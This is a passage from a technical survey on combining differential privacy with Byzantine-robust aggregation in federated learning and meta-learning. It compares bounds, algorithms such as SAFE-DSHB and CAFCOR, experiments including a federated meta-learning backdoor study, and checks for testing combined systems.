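ByzULDP matches the bound, up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the error function, when that function is strongly convex and attackers make up a fixed share of the participants. The error functions of neural networks are not strongly convex, and for them the guarantee contains the square root of the privacy term, so a term of 0.0001 could become about 0.01. The analysis also assumes that participants take one gradient step per round, instead of the many steps that make federated averaging practical on phones.

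### ByzULDP in experiments

Xiang and colleagues tested ByzULDP on images of handwritten digits and clothing, with 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious. Each participant held images from only two of the ten classes, and training ran for 800 rounds under four kinds of attack. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate rule. Centred clipping was the only other rule within ByzULDP to reach a meaningful accuracy. Of the rules tested, only these two need less noise as the number of participants grows. The median and the geometric median, which can withstand many attacks without privacy noise, needed too much noise to be useful. The trimmed mean also beat CAFCOR, a method in which participants add the noise themselves.

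Server momentum often helped even without privacy noise, because mixing every update with the same earlier result makes honest updates more alike. On digit classification, it raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 80.7% to 83.3% under an attack that makes changes small enough to pass as honest variation, and from 67.5% to 87.1% under another attack. But under the first attack, it lowered the median's accuracy from 38.9% to 21.6%.

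These tasks are easy and have many participants, all of whom can take part in every round. The results provide little evidence about small consortia, where user-level privacy requires far more noise.

ByzULDP also does not solve the problem that PRIME addresses. If the malicious 10% in the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions send an update in which every coordinate is 1, no single coordinate looks unusual. The trimmed mean therefore keeps most of these values and shifts by about 0.1 in each coordinate, a total distance of about 10. A filter would detect the inflated variance in that direction. The server could replace the trimmed mean with a filter, but it would first have to limit how much one participant can change the filter's result, and PRIME's method for doing this would require millions of participants for a model of this size.

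## Getting both when the server is not trusted

Participants who do not trust the server must each add noise to their updates before sending them, so that it never sees the true ones. The server must then look for malicious updates among honest ones that consist mostly of noise.

Suppose 100 participants train a model with 10,000 parameters. In each round, each participant averages the gradients of 100 records, clipped to a length of at most 1, and adds noise to give each record differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. By the classical formula for Gaussian noise, the standard deviation must be 0.21 in every coordinate. The average gradient has a length of at most 1, but the noisy update has a length of about 21, so the server could not detect a malicious update of that length by its size. A trusted server would inspect the updates before noise is added, when honest ones have a length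 of at most 1, and then add noise with a hundredth of this standard deviation to their average.

### A negative result from 2021

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, concluded that the standard methods for the two protections are practically incompatible in large models. They judged aggregation rules by (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which requires that in every round the server's result points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient. The only known way to check this was to use a sufficient condition, that the total standard deviation of the honest updates is at most k times the length of the true gradient. The value of k depends on the rule and on the share of malicious participants. With n participants, f of them malicious, the rule MDA averages the n − f updates that lie closest together and has one of the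 largest values, k = (n − f)/(√8·f). If 10% of participants are malicious, this k is about 3.2.

In the example, the noise alone is 21 times as long as the longest possible gradient, so the condition fails. The noise shrinks in proportion to the batch size, so each participant would need about 670 records per batch instead of 100 to meet the condition. The required batch size also grows with √d. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues give a figure of more than 5,000 records. Including their constants gives about 17,000 for 10% malicious participants, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

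Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 participants were malicious, and the server used MDA. With batches of 50, training succeeded despite either the noise or the attacks alone, but was noticeably worse with both. Training with both succeeded when batches were increased to 500, whereas batches of ten were enough when there was no noise and no attack. They therefore described the conflict as hard, but not strictly impossible, to resolve in practice.

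Later work objected that the criterion was too strict. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proved that no rule can meet it once participants add noise, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near the best model but the noise does not. Training can still work, since noise that misdirects one round partly cancels over many. The paper relaxed the criterion to apply only while the gradient is longer than some η, and proved that training then reaches a gradient of about that length. With larger batches and a better choice of rule, the researchers got reasonable accuracy on two simple image datasets. They have since added a note to the paper, in which they call the original criterion restrictive and recommend a later analysis.

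### What the two protections must cost

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues replaced the criterion with (f, κ)-robustness, which limits how far the server's result may lie from the honest average. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and item-level privacy, and proved that every method that is both private and robust has an error of at least the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G²

The error here is the amount by which the honest participants' average loss exceeds its minimum. The formula omits constants and logarithms.

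The first term is the error that privacy adds when there are no attackers. If a participant averages m records, one record moves the average by about 1/m, so hiding it takes noise with a variance of about 1/(ε²m²) in each coordinate. Over d coordinates the total variance is d/(ε²m²), and averaging n participants divides it by n. A trusted server could add the noise once to the average of all nm records, which would divide it by n² instead.

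The last term is the familiar error that attackers cause when honest participants disagree. The middle term is the additional error from having both protections. Noise makes honest participants appear to disagree even if their data are identical. This apparent disagreement has a variance of 1/(ε²m²) along any one direction, which replaces G².

The middle term is f/d times the first. With ten malicious participants and 10,000 parameters, the interaction term is therefore only a thousandth of the privacy term, whatever the values of n, m and ε. The table gives all three terms for d = 10,000, ε = 1 and G = 1, with records scaled to a length of 1.

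| System | Privacy | Interaction | Attackers and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals, 1 malicious, 10,000 records each | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 phones, 10 malicious, 100 records each | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 phones, 10 malicious, 1 record each | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An estimate with an error above 1 is useless here, since guessing zero would do as well. The last row also applies to user-level privacy, where everything a participant holds counts as one record. An untrusted server is therefore a realistic option for hospitals that each hold many patients' records and want to protect individual records, but a poor one for a thousand phones whose owners want user-level protection.

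Allouah and colleagues describe their result as a fundamental trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy, but their formula supports a milder reading. The formula ignores constant factors, so its middle term makes no difference to the sum when the model has more parameters than there are attackers, as in almost any neural network. Using both protections then reduces accuracy by about as much as the two separate losses added together. The researchers acknowledge this but add that the interaction between the protections stays small only with a suitable aggregation rule.

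### How the proof works, and where it applies

The privacy term comes from the case where the algorithm receives n copies of the same dataset. It then estimates that dataset's average using n separate private channels. By the advanced composition theorem, the channels together have a privacy parameter of about ε√n, ignoring logarithms. By an earlier result, any procedure with overall privacy parameter ε′ has a squared error of at least about d/(ε′²m²). Substituting ε√n for ε′ gives the first term.

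The last term comes from the earlier argument about ten hospitals, whose updates fit two different groups of attackers.

The middle term combines the two ideas. Suppose three participants have records that average a, 1 and −1, and one participant is malicious. The honest average is (a + 1)/2 if the third is malicious and (a − 1)/2 if the second is. The best compromise is a/2, so the server's answer has to depend on a. But the first participant's records are private, so nobody can estimate a with a squared error below about 1/(ε²m²). For n participants, of whom f are malicious, Allouah and colleagues derive a bound of (f/n)/(ε²m²).

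The theorem holds only for very small ε:

ε ≤ 1 / (4·√(2n·ln(m + 1)))

For the ten hospitals in the table, this limit is about 0.018, and for 1,000 phones with 100 records each it is 0.0026. Hardly anyone trains with such strong privacy. The limit comes from the first part of the proof, where the combined ε of all n channels must stay below 1. The argument for the middle term covers any ε below 1. Allouah and colleagues say that a different technique would remove the restriction but give a slightly weaker bound. The theorem also limits δ and applies only to methods with a small error, at most (f + 1)/(100(n − f)). It therefore does not prove that the table's figures are the best possible at ε = 1, although an algorithm achieves them up to constants and logarithms.

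### SAFE-DSHB

That algorithm is SAFE-DSHB, short for "safe distributed stochastic heavy ball" (heavy ball is an older name for momentum). A round has four steps:

1. Each participant draws a random batch of b records, clips each record's gradient to a length of at most C, and averages the results.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the average.
3. It updates a running average of its noisy gradients, and sends that to the server.
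4. The server combines the running averages with SMEA, the rule that averages the group of n − f updates with the smallest maximum variance, and updates the model.

As in private federated averaging, the final error does not depend on the number of rounds, T. The noise in each round has to grow with √T, but momentum and shrinking step sizes average it over the rounds, which cancels this growth.

The batch size also cancels out, because each record in a smaller batch has more influence but is less likely to be chosen. The 2021 requirement that batches grow with √d therefore no longer applies, and the total number of records per participant matters instead.

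If the error function is strongly convex and no gradient is longer than C, SAFE-DSHB matches the lower bound up to a factor of ln(1/δ) in the privacy term. For neural networks, the guarantee is weaker and, like ByzULDP's, contains the square root of the noise terms.

### Why the median does worse

Like the trimmed mean in ByzULDP, the median cannot filter out small shifts that line up across many coordinates. Suppose ten of the 100 participants in the opening example each send an update in which every coordinate is 0.21, one standard deviation of the noise. They shift the median by a total distance of about 3, three times the maximum length of an honest gradient. Noise from the honest participants also moves the median by about 3, but in a new direction each round, so it averages out over many rounds while the attackers' shift does not.

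SMEA can detect the push because the ten updates raise the variance along their shared direction to about 40, while the honest updates alone have a variance of at most about 6 in any direction. It would therefore exclude most of the attackers.

The guarantees reflect this difference. The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on the total variance of the noise over all d coordinates, which multiplies the interaction term by d. With ten attackers, the interaction term is then ten times as large as the privacy term, instead of a thousandth as large.

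A later experiment agrees with the theory. Allouah and colleagues tested CAF, the faster alternative to SMEA, on handwritten digits with 15 participants, five of whom had flipped their labels. The experiment used only as much noise as would be needed with a trusted server, with ε = 13.7 for single records. CAF reached about 90% accuracy, nearly the same as without an attack. The median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean reached little more than 50% at best.

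The same approach works with compressed updates. In *FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025), participants shorten their noisy running averages with a random projection, which nearly preserves the distances between them. The server applies the robust rule to the shortened averages and expands the result. The paper proves that this keeps the robustness guarantee while reducing how much data each participant uploads.

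### Noise that cancels between participants

The privacy term is n times larger than with a trusted server because every participant's noise remains in the average. In 2025, Allouah and colleagues proposed CAFCOR, which removes most of this noise. As in secure aggregation, each pair of participants shares a secret random seed and uses it to generate noise that cancels in the sum. Each participant also adds a little noise of its own to protect the final average.

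CAFCOR's noise is smaller than the masks in secure aggregation. It is only large enough for differential privacy (DP), so the server can still compare updates and filter them with CAF. Individual updates are as noisy as under local DP, so attackers are just as hard to spot, but the average is less noisy.

Noise shared with a malicious participant may not cancel, because nobody can force that participant to add its half. The error therefore grows with f. The table shows the main error term for user-level privacy, ignoring constants and logarithms.

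| Method | Error | Relative size for n = 100, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted server adds the noise | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| CAFCOR | (f + 1)·d/(n²ε²) | 6 |
| Each participant adds independent noise | d/(nε²) | 100 |
| CAFCOR with the trimmed mean instead of CAF | f·d/(nε²) | 500 |

With a few attackers, CAFCOR performs almost as well as methods that rely on a trusted server. The last row shows that its noise is useless without a suitable aggregation rule.

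The guarantee holds even if the malicious participants give their seeds to the server. The server can then subtract the noise that malicious participants share with honest ones, but not the noise that honest participants share with each other. If at least one malicious participant withholds its seeds from the server, the honest participants do not need any noise of their own, because the noise they share with that participant gives the same protection.

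CAFCOR assumes that the server follows the protocol and that everyone takes part in every round. A phone that lost its connection would leave its half of the noise uncancelled, just as an attacker might, so the method suits institutions better than phones.

In experiments with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on images of clothing. A trusted server with no attackers did equally well, while independent noise gave accuracy of around 30% or less. If the attackers shared their seeds with the server, accuracy on the digits fell by eight percentage points. But the user-level ε was 26 to 28 for digits and almost 40 for clothing. At ε = 26.4, the definition lets one user's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 290 billion. The experiments show that cancelling noise gives much higher accuracy than independent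 noise, but not that the method works at a meaningful level of privacy.

### Dropping the limit on gradients

The guarantees for SAFE-DSHB and CAFCOR assume that no honest gradient is longer than C. This is false even for simple quadratic error functions, whose gradients grow without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. In practice, participants clip long gradients, which distorts them, and the guarantees do not account for this distortion.

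In March 2026, Islamov and colleagues published Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, which does not need this assumption. Each participant keeps a running average v of its gradients and a record g of what it has reported so far. It clips the difference v − g, adds noise and sends the result to the server. The participant then adds a small fraction of the clipped difference to g, and the server adds the same fraction of the noisy message to its own record for that participant. The server applies a robust rule to these records. As g catches up with v, the difference becomes small enough that clipping no longer distorts it. Adding only a small fraction keeps noise from building up in the server's records.

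The price is a much weaker guarantee. For a fraction α of malicious participants and h honest ones, the bound on the squared gradient is proportional to R + R^(2/3), where R is of the order of

√d/(√h·ε) + √α·√d/ε + √α

With d = 10,000, ε close to 1 and ten malicious participants out of 100, the three terms are about 10.5, 32 and 0.3. R multiplies a constant that is at least comparable to the squared gradient at the start of training, so when R is above 1, training is not guaranteed to make any progress. Adding participants shrinks the first term but not the second, which falls below 1 only if fewer than 0.01% of participants are malicious. More records per participant don't help, because the noise has to hide the whole clipped message.

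Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because their bound has the same form as the 2023 lower bound. But their interaction term contains √d, while the interaction term in the lower bound does not depend on d. One reason is that they use the weaker definition of robustness, which is based on total variance and also covers the median. They list closing the remaining gaps as future work.

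The algorithm did better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. With 20 honest participants, varying numbers of attackers and ε between 3 and 23, it matched or beat SAFE-DSHB under two attacks. All the tests used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, so there is no evidence yet about harder tasks.

### When more noise narrows the gap between training and new data

The 2023 lower bound applies to error on the participants' own records. A model also has to work on new records, and the difference between its error on those and its error on the participants' records is called generalisation error. In July 2026, Boudou and colleagues showed that when some participants are malicious, strengthening privacy first increases generalisation error and then reduces it.

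They studied SAFE-DSHB without momentum and asked how much the model could change if one honest record changed. A model that depends heavily on single records tends to generalise poorly. In the worst case they construct, the attackers know every record except one and want to make the model depend on it. The attackers first use the honest participants' noisy updates to infer whether the record is present, which is a membership inference attack. They then push the model in a direction that depends on the answer.

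Noise spreads out the honest updates, so SMEA tolerates a larger push, but it also makes the membership test less reliable. When privacy is weak, the test usually still succeeds and more noise mainly lets the attackers push further, but when privacy is strong, they can no longer tell which way to push. The turning point comes when the noise in each coordinate is of the order of C√T/m.

Beyond that point, the general bound from differential privacy applies. Changing one record can change the expected loss on any example by at most (e^ε − 1 + δ) times the largest possible loss. This bound is trivial for ε above about 0.7, but at ε = 0.1 it is about 11% of the largest loss, and it approaches zero as ε and δ do.

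The researchers tested the prediction with only seven participants because SMEA is too slow for many more. One participant was malicious in most tests, and each honest participant had 200 records. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise levels tested correspond to an ε between about 27 and 0.1. Generalisation error rose and then fell as the researchers added noise, on both artificial data and handwritten digits. Results for a small neural network on photographs were similar but harder to interpret, and the theory does not cover that case. Individual runs varied a lot, so the pattern is clear only in averages.

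This does not contradict the lower bound, because a model's error on new records is the sum of its training error and its generalisation error. As ε shrinks, the privacy term in the training error grows as 1/ε², and the model depends less on anyone's data. Eventually it performs about equally on training records and new ones because it has learned little. Designers should therefore judge a private, robust system by its test accuracy, not by how small the gap is between training and test accuracy.

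Boudou and colleagues add that practical privacy budgets usually lie on the weak side of the turning point, where more noise increases both kinds of error. They suggest relaxing the threat model instead, with cryptographic checks on what participants send or with shared randomness like CAFCOR's.

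## Meta-learning, where each contribution is a whole task

Most of the methods described so far train one model for everybody. In meta-learning, participants share only a starting point, and each adapts it to its own task, such as recognising the faces of one person's friends. Each update therefore summarises a whole task, often one with very few records.

### The objective and one outer step

Lin, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Real-Time Edge Intelligence in the Making*, write out the federated version. Each participant splits its records into a training part and a test part. It starts from the shared parameters θ and takes one step on the training part:

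φᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ; training part)

The aim is to find the θ from which the adapted models make the smallest error on the test parts, where wᵢ is participant i's share of all records:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(φᵢ; test part)

To improve θ, each participant needs the gradient of its test error with respect to θ, not φᵢ. By the chain rule, this is

uᵢ = (I − α∇²Lᵢ(θ; training part)) · ∇Lᵢ(φᵢ; test part)

The participant takes a step θᵢ = θ − βuᵢ, and the server sets the new θ to Σᵢ wᵢθᵢ. This is the federated form of MAML. A simpler method, Reptile, avoids MAML's second derivatives by moving θ part of the way towards the adapted parameters. If θ moves all the way, Reptile is the same as federated averaging followed by local adaptation.

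The server does the same thing as in federated averaging, but the result can be very different. Suppose two participants have the errors ½θ² and 2(θ − 10)². Ordinary training minimises the sum of these errors and ends at θ = 8. With a step size of α = 0.2, one step of adaptation takes the first participant 20% of the way to its optimum and the second 80% of the way. Meta-learning minimises the total error after this step, so it ends at θ = 2, closer to the optimum of the participant that adapts slowly. The total error after adapting from θ = 2 is 6.4, compared with 20.8 from θ = 8.

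### What changes for each threat

A meta-learning update is still a list of d numbers, so the server can still try to invert it, clip it or take the median across updates. But each update may come from only five or ten records, so averaging hides each record less. Honest tasks also differ by design, so a malicious task can look like an unusual honest one. New users then adapt the finished model to their own data and inherit any fault it has.

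A newcomer that publishes its adapted model also needs protection, which *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Regression via Meta-Learning* (2024) provides. It trains a model on simulated datasets with the privacy noise already added, so the model learns to make calibrated predictions from noisy data. Because the training data is simulated, there are no contributors to protect or distrust, but the method requires a good simulator.

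### Protecting a record or a whole task

A shared model can reveal that a person took part even to someone who has none of the records it trained on. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, trained models in which participants shared everything except the last layer. Their attacker could query the shared part and had a few of the target's posts or photographs. The attack works because the shared part gives unusually related outputs for records from the same participant.

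At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack identified 98.5% of participants when given Stack Overflow posts used in training, and 8.2% when given other posts by the same people on the programming site. For photographs of celebrities, the figures were 61.2% and 2.9%. Clipping gradients during training did not prevent the attack.

Hiding a participant's whole dataset is called task-level privacy. It is the same as user-level DP when each participant has one task. Li, Khodak and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Meta-Learning*, distinguish four guarantees:

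| Their name | Who adds the noise | What it hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Server | Whole task | Other participants and newcomers |
| Local | Participant | Whole task | The server as well |
| Task-global | Participant | Single records | The server as well |
| Task-local | The person behind each record | Single records | Even the participant, such as a hospital |

They chose the third for their own method. Each participant trains on its records with noisy gradient descent and sends the result to the server. The participant then adapts the starting point again without noise and does not share the resulting model.

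The method was tested on next-word prediction in Shakespeare and Wikipedia texts, at three privacy levels. Accuracy was 78% to 92% of the non-private figure for Shakespeare and 72% to 83% for Wikipedia. When whole tasks were hidden from the server, the corresponding figures were only about 55% and 50%, even at the weakest privacy level. Hiding whole tasks is a stronger guarantee, so part of the difference comes from protecting a larger unit.

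They also tested image models that had to learn five new classes from five examples each. Without meta-learning, accuracy was about 62% on handwritten characters (Omniglot) and 36% on photographs (mini-ImageNet). Meta-learning with record-level privacy was more accurate than this at a single-digit ε, but hiding whole tasks from the server made it less accurate than no meta-learning. The experiments used a million training tasks, far more than any group of hospitals could supply.

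Task-level privacy is more practical with a trusted server. In *Task-level Differentially Private Meta Learning* (Zhou and Bassily, 2022), each participant minimises its own error plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − h‖², for moving away from a shared vector h. It then sends the server λ(h − w), where w is its solution. The server treats each participant's vector as the gradient of a single data point, averages these gradients and adds noise. *Adaptive Clipping for Privacy-Preserving Few-Shot Learning* (2025) brings task-level privacy to MAML, Reptile and the related Meta-SGD, using a clipping limit that adapts during training.

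The guarantees of both approaches include an error of about V/√m, where V measures how far the tasks' best parameters lie from the best common starting point. They differ in the error that privacy adds, which is about d·ln(1/δ)/(ε²m²) in Li and colleagues' bound and √(d·ln(1/δ))/(εn) in Zhou and Bassily's. The table gives these terms, without constants, for d = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| System | Single records, untrusted server | Whole tasks, trusted server |
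|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals, 10,000 records each | 0.0014 | 37 |
| 1,000 phones, 100 records each | 14 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 phones, 10 records each | 1,400 | 0.0037 |

The first bound does not improve with more participants. This is probably too pessimistic, because the participants' noise should partly cancel in the starting point. Both bounds assume convex error functions, which rules out neural networks. Even so, they suggest that hospitals should protect single records and large phone systems should protect whole tasks.

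### The price of serving newcomers

Publishing a starting point that anyone can adapt takes more noise than giving each participant a finished model. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari et al., 2024) proves this with a simple problem. Each record contains d values of +1 or −1, and each of n participants wants the average of one of them. A server that answers each participant separately has to compute only n averages, but a published summary has to cover all d because a newcomer might need any of them.

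For d = 10,000, 1,000 participants and ε = 0.1, a published summary has a squared error of about 1, which is no better than guessing zero. Separate answers have an error of about 0.1 when privacy must hold even if all the other participants pool their answers to attack one person. If each attacker sees only one answer, the error is about 0.001, almost the same as without privacy. A consortium that does not need to serve newcomers can add much less noise by keeping each participant's model separate.

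Privacy also benefits newcomers. If the published starting point is private, adding one more task to the training data would hardly have changed it, so it must work nearly as well for a newcomer from the same population as for the participants.

### Very few records per task

In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which a shared linear map reduces d features to k, and each participant separates two classes with a flat boundary in the smaller space. They proved that k + 2 records per task are enough to learn the map and k + 1 are not. A flat boundary can separate almost any k + 1 points, however they are labelled, so those points give no information about the map. With k + 2 points, a wrong map makes some tasks impossible to fit, so the learner chooses the map that leaves the fewest such tasks.

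This takes many tasks. In the simplest case, k is 1 and larger values always mean "yes", so two records per task are enough. Reaching an error of 10% with d = 1,000 then takes about 230,000 tasks, ignoring constants. For k = 5 and seven records per task, the bound is about 10¹⁴ tasks. Once the map is known, a newcomer also needs about k/e² records to find its own boundary with an error of e, which is more than the participants had.

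The proof assumes honest participants and provides no privacy protection, but the method is in principle suited to both robustness and privacy. Changing one task changes the number of impossible tasks by at most one, so the server could pick a map at random from a finite list, favouring maps with low counts, as in the general conversion from robust to private estimators. But in the simplest case, a map's 10% error may be detectable in only about 1% of tasks, so a slightly larger share of attackers could hide the error. For k = 5, that share is far below one in a million.

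### Robust meta-learning

"Robust meta-learning" can mean robustness to altered inputs or to malicious participants. Lin and colleagues, for example, propose a robust version of their algorithm that trains the model to withstand altered inputs, such as a slightly changed photograph. This does not protect against malicious participants, because it relies on every participant to run the training faithfully.

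Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, do consider malicious contributors. Their attacker inspects all the data and replaces every record in a fraction of the tasks. Each honest task is a linear regression of one of k types, and each type has its own list of d coefficients. The server learns the types in three steps:

1. It multiplies each record's features by its label. The resulting vectors vary most in the directions of the types' coefficients, so the server looks for the k directions of greatest variation.
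2. It projects the larger tasks onto these directions and groups them into k clusters.
3. It assigns the smaller tasks to the clusters and estimates each type's coefficients more precisely.

Attackers can distort the first step with a few extreme records, so the server sets aside the records with the highest and lowest scores along the candidate directions. If this changes the average score noticeably, the server puts back those below a random threshold and repeats. Without this second filter, it would discard too many honest records.

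A newcomer then needs only about log k records to find out which type it belongs to. The larger training tasks also need only about log k records each, whereas an earlier method needed about √k. However, the number of these larger tasks required grows faster than any fixed power of k.

The method tolerates few attackers. With k equally common types, the first step withstands a malicious share of about 1/k⁴, up from 1/k⁸ for earlier filters. For ten types, that is one task in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million. Kong and colleagues prove that this is the best possible under their assumptions about the data. Even the final step needs a malicious share below e/k to reach an error of e, because all the attackers can pose as the same type. If 1% of tasks are malicious and there are ten types, the malicious ones can make up about a tenth of one type.

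To distinguish unusual tasks from malicious ones, the method requires every honest type to be more common than the attackers. Otherwise, the attackers could erase a whole type, so a hospital that is the only one of its kind would not be safe. The theory also assumes linear relationships and normally distributed features. The server has access to every record.

### Backdoors and local adaptation

Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* that adapting a model to clean data mostly fails to remove a backdoor. They used Reptile to train image models with four participants, three of whom took part in each round. The attacker took part in one round, using images of one class labelled as another, and tripled its update. The table shows how often the model then gave the attacker's label to new images with the trigger.

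| | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 77% | 55% |
| After further honest training (50 and 100 rounds) | 50% | 48% |
| Accuracy on other classes, before and after the attack | above 99%, above 98% | above 60%, about 50% |

Each honest participant then adapted the attacked model for 500 steps, ten times as many as usual. The backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time on Omniglot and about half the time on mini-ImageNet. Including correctly labelled images of the misclassified class lowered its success rate by only about 10 points on Omniglot and 20 on mini-ImageNet. Adapting on clean data has little effect on a backdoor because that data rarely contains the trigger.

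The attack is strong, since one of the three participants is malicious and triples its update. Limiting the length of updates would weaken it, and the drop in accuracy on mini-ImageNet would be easy to notice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that backdoors survive adaptation than that they are easy to plant.

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that each participant can apply alone. The participant mixes the shared parameters with random ones, at 30% to 70%, retrains them, and then classifies each image by comparing it with their own labelled examples instead of using the shared model's final layer. This reduced the backdoor's success to about 20%, which is chance level with five classes. The defence works with secure aggregation because nobody has to inspect updates. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) also aims to resist backdoors without inspecting individual updates.

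With the defence, accuracy stayed above 96% on Omniglot but fell to about 35% on mini-ImageNet. Li and colleagues reached 36% on the same kind of test without any meta-learning. The set-ups differed, but the comparison suggests the defence discarded most of what the participants had learned together.

### Combining the two protections

The private methods above assume honest participants, and Kong and colleagues' robust method does not provide privacy. But an outer step averages n vectors, so the earlier rules for combining updates can replace the average. With a trusted server, ByzULDP's clipping, trimmed mean and noise would give task-level privacy regardless of how participants computed their updates. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness also applies to any vectors.

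Record-level privacy is harder to extend to meta-learning. SAFE-DSHB clips each record's gradient, so one record among m has only about 1/m of the influence on the average. In MAML, changing one training record changes φᵢ, and therefore the gradients of all the test records. Clipping each test record's gradient no longer limits one training record's influence to about 1/m, and the noise may have to be about m times larger. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise throughout local training.

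The problem is worse when tasks are small. In the earlier example with 1,000 phones, SAFE-DSHB's privacy term rises from 0.001 to 0.4 if each phone has five records instead of 100.

Adaptation removes some of the differences between tasks. In the example with two participants, the ordinary gradients at θ = 2 are 2 and −32, while the meta-learning gradients are 1.28 and −1.28. Less disagreement between honest participants makes malicious contributions harder to disguise, although the remaining disagreement still limits how low the error can go. Filters such as PRIME are harder to apply to meta-learning, because having several types of task increases the variance in the directions that separate them, and the filter may then remove the rarest type.

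The argument that privacy helps newcomers assumes that changing one honest task leaves the others unchanged. This can fail if attackers can see the honest tasks, because they can change all of their own tasks in response.

### Personalisation as a partial remedy

Privacy and robustness methods both limit the influence of unusual participants, who may then be better off training alone. Local adaptation can recover some of the lost accuracy, and it needs no further privacy noise as long as the adapted model stays with the participant.

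*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) measured this for next-word prediction with 80,000 Reddit users and for photographs divided among 100 simulated participants. It used either clipping with noise or the median, but not both. The fourth column below compares each adapted model with an adapted model that had no defence.

| Task and defence | Accuracy lost to the defence | Regained by adaptation | Remaining gap | Better off alone, before and after adaptation |
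|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, noise | 1.4 points | 2.1 | 1.6 | 21%, 2% |
| Words, median | 2.8 points | 2.1 | 3.0 | 52%, 19% |
| Photographs, noise | 7.8 points | 6.8 | 4.0 | 11%, 0% |
| Photographs, median | 11.9 points | 6.3 | 8.5 | 34%, 0% |

Yu and colleagues say that adaptation makes up for the lost accuracy, but their averages fully support this only for word prediction with noise. Adaptation also improves the undefended model, so a gap remains between the defended and undefended models in every case. Adaptation still gives most people a reason to take part. The exceptions are mainly Reddit users under median aggregation, which probably excluded their updates so completely that the shared model was a poor starting point for them.

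The privacy results are weaker evidence because the study added so little noise. One participant could move the average by up to 0.15, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. That is a noise multiplier of about 0.07, compared with 5.16 in Google's trusted-hardware system. The word model did not converge with more noise, so the study does not show that adaptation can restore the accuracy of a model trained with meaningful privacy.

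A system designed for personalisation from the start can keep the noise away from the personal part of each model. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, analyse linear models in which participants share a map from d features to k and each keeps k coefficients private. In each round, a participant fits its own coefficients and sends a clipped gradient for the map, and the server adds noise to the average. Ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows when participants are too alike, the error is about

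d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m

With d = 100, k = 5, ε = 1 and 10,000 participants with 50 records each, the terms are 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.1. Nearly all the error comes from fitting five coefficients to 50 records, and privacy adds almost nothing. A participant training alone would have to fit 100 coefficients to the same 50 records. The privacy term is about dk = 500 times smaller than in earlier work, but it would be 5 with only 100 participants, so this approach also needs a large population. It assumes that every participant is honest, and a malicious one could distort the map that everyone shares.

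## Testing a system that claims both protections

Testing privacy and robustness separately can miss failures that appear only when a system combines them. The five checks below therefore apply to the complete system. The first two require only its documentation, so they come before any experiments.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulates 20 banks or hospitals that train a model to detect fraud or clinical risk. The paper carries journal dates from 2024 but appeared online in September 2026. The simulation uses 12,000 artificial records with 24 features, and about 30% of the records belong to the class the model should detect. In each of 60 rounds, every participant clips its update to a length of 3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each coordinate. The server then takes a trimmed mean, dropping the six highest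 and six lowest values in each coordinate. Five participants are malicious and use a sign-flipping attack, in which they compute an honest update and multiply it by −2.

The table includes the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the risky cases without many false alarms.

| Set-up | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
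| Plain averaging, attacked | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Privacy only, attacked | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Robustness only, attacked | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Both, attacked | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Nayak stresses that the combination's F1 score is about four times that of plain averaging. According to the table, the combination keeps about a quarter of the benefit of robust aggregation, though Nayak says it keeps most of it. The combined system is also less accurate than a model that called every record harmless, which would be about 70% accurate.

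### 1. Compare the threat models

For each defence, a designer should list its assumptions about who can be trusted and what attackers can do, then check that the defences' assumptions are consistent with each other. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) suggests a scale for each threat. For privacy, participants may trust the server, a "shuffler" that hides who sent which message, secret randomness they share with one another, or nobody. For robustness, attackers may corrupt data, send arbitrary updates or plant backdoors.

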